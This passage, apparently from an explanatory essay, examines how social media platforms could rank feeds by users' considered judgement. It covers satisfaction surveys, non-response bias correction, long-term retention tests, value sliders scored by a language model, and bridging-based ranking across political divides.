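The browser-extension experiments reordered feeds by researchers' judgements of which posts were hostile or constructive. To rank by users' own judgement, a platform would need to know which posts each user would, on reflection, be glad to have seen. It cannot record that directly, but it can ask some users, look for behaviour that indicates endorsement better than clicks do, or let users set the ranking themselves.

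### Learning from survey answers

A platform can show a question such as "Was this worth your time?" under a small random sample of posts. It can then train a model to predict how any user would answer about any post, and add the prediction to the ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys.

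Under X's August weights, the stranger's demand that cyclists pay road tax scored 0.17 and the friend's vegetable garden post scored 0.095. Suppose X added a survey term with a weight of 0.25, and the model predicted a 70% chance that the user would call the garden post worth her time and a 30% chance for the road tax post. The garden post would gain 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 and reach 0.27, while the road tax post would gain 0.075 and reach 0.245, so the garden post would rank higher. The order reverses at any survey weight above about 0.19. Below that, the survey term raises both scores without changing which post comes first. A company can therefore truthfully say it ranks by surveys while engagement still decides most of the order.

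Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent version for Facebook's short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Engineers convert the ratings to yes or no and train a small model on them, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. The small model might learn, for instance, that people give low ratings to videos they are likely to finish but unlikely to like or share. When the new model identified a video as a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Facebook's older rules.

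In a test on more than 10 million users, the survey term raised high ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.8% and increased total engagement by 5.2%. These figures suggest that a company can listen to users without losing engagement or revenue. However, Meta's announcement doesn't give the test's length or margin of error, and companies have little reason to publicise changes that lost them money.

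#### Few answers, and not from everyone

Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the Chinese company Kuaishou. The platform shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That makes fewer than 100 answers per million views.

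If engineers mixed these answers with the behavioural data, the clicks and watch times would outweigh them. Li and colleagues give the answers their own small set of parameters, which training on behaviour cannot overwrite. They also add a training term that compares pairs of videos and pushes the main model to score one that satisfied a user above one that did not. In week-long tests in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.5% and 0.9%, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 1.1% and 0.7%, and watch time rose by about half a percent.

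Predictions for individual users remain poor. One platform told the workshop that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Such weak predictions can still improve a feed on average over thousands of posts, but they will often be wrong about what a particular person thinks of a particular post.

The people who answer surveys also differ from those who don't, which causes non-response bias. Suppose a platform surveys 500 heavy users, 80% of whom liked a video, and 500 light users, 40% of whom liked it. Overall, 60% liked it. If 4% of the heavy users and 1% of the light users respond, the platform gets 20 answers from heavy users, 16 of them positive, and 5 from light users, 2 of them positive. It would conclude that 18 out of 25, or 72%, liked the video.

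Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, addressed this problem at Google. The usual correction is to weight each answer by 1 divided by the person's estimated chance of responding. Each heavy user's answer then counts 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 times and each light user's 100 times. That gives 16 × 25 + 2 × 100 = 600 positive answers out of 1,000, or the correct 60%. But the correction works only for differences the platform can observe. If light users who disliked the video were less likely to respond than light users who enjoyed it, the estimate would still be too high.

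The timing of the question can also exclude people. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so viewers who swipe away in disgust before then are not asked. In-feed surveys can instead ask specifically about bad experiences. *USM* (2024) describes a system that predicts such complaints and adjusts for who submits a survey. In A/B tests, it reduced the rates at which people reported sexual or inappropriate content by 1.4% to 3.9%.

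#### The choice of question

Workshop participants said that when surveys ask users whether something was "worth your time", it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. This may be why YouTube once offered "not good" and four grades of praise, the highest being "absolutely outstanding". Answers also depend on whether a survey asks if a post makes the user angry or if it would make people angry.

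*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compared three survey questions on a large platform's video feed, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. It tested whether the answers helped predict if a person would watch videos on the platform the next day. A model without survey data was right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" made no difference, and adding answers about matching interests raised accuracy only to 78.2%. Adding answers about how likely the person was to return to the platform for similar posts raised it to 83.0%.

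Bakhshi and colleagues therefore built their ranking on the question about returning. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, and a penalty if it is below 0.38. The penalty grows as the chance falls. The researchers set the lower threshold so that about 60% of demotions would be correct. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, while "not interested" taps fell by 2.6% and reported content fell by 1.4%.

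Those are improvements, but the question measures endorsement less closely than the one it outperformed. Someone who regrets her evenings on the app could honestly answer that she is very likely to return. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits will tend to discard questions that reveal this regret. Engineers also use "satisfaction" loosely. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports that correcting biased satisfaction labels improved every "user satisfaction" metric in week-long tests, but the metrics it lists are retention, time in the app, viewing, likes, follows, shares and comments.

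Designers can also choose survey questions to get the answers they want. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. A company that does this is presenting a decision its staff had already made as the users' own. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but a company should defend it as its own policy.

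Surveys are harder for people who post to game than likes or reports, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. The prediction model is easier to game. If it learns that people value the posts they save, people who post will start asking everyone to save their posts, and the company will need new survey answers to detect that saves no longer indicate much about what people value. Honest answers also don't guarantee a varied feed. When Milli re-sorted tweets by stated preference, people saw fewer tweets by their political opponents.

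### Better signals and longer tests

Because answers are so scarce, platforms also look for behaviour that is more informative than a click. Participants in the workshop generally thought that actions taking more time, effort or intention better predicted whether people would keep using the platform. Examples were bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment instead of a short one. But effort doesn't always indicate approval, because people also write long comments when they are furious.

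Anger and impulse are less likely to explain why someone saves a post and comes back to it. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that learns from these return visits, and reports that it improved long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users. Earlier attempts to make Pinterest's recommendations more diverse had reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%.

Dismissals are informative too, although Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It trained a model to predict when someone would dislike a post, using signals such as clicks on the small X that hides it. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. This is one of the few results in which the same change improved users' ratings of posts and reduced inflammatory material.

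Platforms can also score a post's quality independently of who is viewing it, for example by having paid raters or a classifier identify clickbait. Such scores clearly put the designers' values in place of the user's. Participants nevertheless believed that many of these scores raise long-term retention, even though high-quality posts often attract less engagement.

#### Losses that turn into gains

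YouTube gave lower scores to videos it judged trashy or tabloid-like. Three weeks later watch time was down 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook tested the reverse by removing some quality terms, chiefly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. An engineer who relied on a two-week A/B test would have rejected YouTube's change and removed Facebook's quality terms.

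These cases are the best answer to the objection that ranking by anything except engagement loses revenue, but they don't show that engagement is useless to a company. Several platforms told the workshop that users with roughly chronological feeds spent much less time and returned less often, for months or years. In Twitter's long-running comparison group, these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The evidence favours combining predicted engagement with other signals rather than dropping it.

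Most of the newer tests are too short to detect a reversal like Facebook's. The Kuaishou tests lasted 7 days, and Meta's test of the question about returning lasted 14 days. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), by a team running an experimental news service, reports finding little or no published work that follows users' experience of a recommender over time.

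Even a two-year retention test measures only whether people keep using a service, so a company also has to ask the people who stay whether they are glad they did.

#### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A platform's ranking keeps learning while the company tries to improve it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a spring 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed.

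Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. The reminders gave it new evidence, so it showed those people more of these videos.

The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reported increases are averages over everyone assigned to the campaign, as in the paper's main method, the effect on the users it reached must have been much greater.

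Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between videos and users' tastes. But their main outcomes all measure usage, which doesn't show whether people welcomed the extra celebrity videos or lost sleep they wanted. The campaign failed to achieve its stated aim. If a platform promotes something for users' long-term good while its ranking still learns from short-term responses, it may end up training the ranking to work against that aim.

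### Letting users set the ranking

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested a ranking that uses people's declared values instead of their reactions to individual posts. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post on the same 19 basic values as in the audit of X, from 0 if the post does not support a value to 6 if it strongly expresses it. The user moves a slider for each value from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A post's score is

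score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where w is the slider setting and v the strength of the value in the post. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and power to −1. A post about neighbours cooking for a bereaved family, with 5 for caring and 2 for tradition, scores 5 + 1 = 6. A politician's boast about humiliating a rival, with 5 for power and 2 for tradition, scores −5 + 1 = −4. The boast goes to the bottom however many replies it would attract.

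In the first of two experiments, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared pairs of 20-post feeds drawn from their own For You posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and tried to identify the one ranked by value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider, but only 61.5% if they had changed more. Someone who adjusts several sliders may therefore struggle to see what difference it made.

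The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feeds, not whether they preferred them or would keep using them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06) between X's order and the order people created with all 19 sliders available, and concluded that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion is too strong, because sorting posts by length would probably also produce an order unrelated to X's.

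#### Whose reading of a post

The sliders rely on the language model to identify which values a post expresses, and people disagree about that. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it strongly expressed concern for all people, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Agreement among people was low overall, and agreement between people and an off-the-shelf language model was even lower.

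Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings were slightly closer to the average rating than an individual person's were (an average error of 0.95 points compared with 1.07). But a model can be close to the average and still misjudge how a particular user reads a post. Epstein and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting a model to each person using a few of that person's own ratings. People agreed with the model's predictions more than they agreed with other people.

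People who post could also exploit value labels. Someone might open an insulting post with a sentence about how much she cares for children to raise its score for caring. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also acknowledge the political risk that a company or government could set the sliders for everyone. Users who set their own sliders may remove whatever would challenge them.

#### Controls that few people touch

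Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that no more than a few percent of people used any ranking control apart from following accounts, so defaults matter far more than options. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, compared with 35% when it was on by default. Putting a control on every post can also increase its use, by as much as tenfold on one platform.

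Newer controls take both approaches. In October 2025 Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to its short videos, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). The tool Meta introduced in 2026 lets users type what they want to see more or less of. Users can type requests that no button covers, such as "local politics, but not before bed". But participants in the 2024 workshop doubted that people who rarely use simple controls would write whole sentences. A typed request also helps only if the system can tell which posts it describes.

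Bluesky offers a way around low use of controls by letting people subscribe to feeds that others have built. A teacher who doesn't want to adjust sliders can choose a science feed that a stranger maintains, and leave it if it disappoints her. Only a few people need to build and maintain feeds, but each subscriber accepts a ranking based on somebody else's values.

Even rarely used controls can help other users, because a dismissed post is often a bad one. But when reports and dismissals affect what others see, organised groups have a reason to report or hide posts they oppose. Some platforms respond by limiting how much these signals count, or by giving less weight to accounts that have misused them.

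### Approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people who usually disagree with each other approve of. In a simple version, the platform scores each post by multiplying the approval rates of two groups. Suppose 70% of left-leaning readers and 10% of right-leaning readers approve of one post, while 35% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 40% to 35%. But the second has the higher bridging score, 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12 compared with 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

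A more flexible version works out the divide from the ratings, so that nobody has to label readers as left or right. It fits a formula such as

predicted approval = average + reader's generosity + post's broad appeal + (reader's position × post's position)

and ranks posts by broad appeal. Take an average of 0.5, equally generous readers, and positions of +1 and −1 for the two sides. If 90% of one side and 10% of the other approve of a post, the formula explains the difference by giving the post a position of 0.4, and its broad appeal is 0. A post that 70% of each side approves of has a position of 0 and a broad appeal of 0.2.

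The formula gives the same answer when one side dominates the audience. If nine in ten readers come from the side that likes the divisive post, its raw approval is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, higher than the other post's 70%, but its broad appeal is still 0. One side therefore gains little by campaigning to push a post up, although a group could cheat by running accounts that pose as opponents.

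Cunningham and colleagues report two tests from inside companies. In 2020 Facebook found that comments which engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality, with more helpful and respectful language. Twitter used bridging to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts. In 2022 its researchers found that readers rated the chosen notes more helpful, and that the notes were better at correcting false beliefs.

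A note is meant to inform everyone who reads the post. A feed also has to serve its owner, and bridging gives no special weight to what she wants. A union member may reasonably prefer a one-sided argument for the nurses' strike to an inoffensive post about hospital car parks, but bridging would rank the car park post higher because of what her opponents think. The case for doing so is that other people benefit from less hostility between the parties, even if she would prefer the strike post.

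This also means that bridging can penalise posts that are true but unpopular. If most of one side refuses to accept that a minority faces discrimination, accurate posts about it will score badly. The designers must also decide which disagreements to bridge. A method that finds the main divide automatically will usually find party politics and may miss other conflicts, such as those between landlords and tenants.

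In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the bridging feed did not significantly reduce polarization on its own. A platform could limit how far bridging overrides users' preferences by using it only to choose the less divisive of two posts that a user wants about equally, much as Milli's second re-sort used out-group animosity only to break ties. The union member would still see the argument for the strike if she clearly preferred it.
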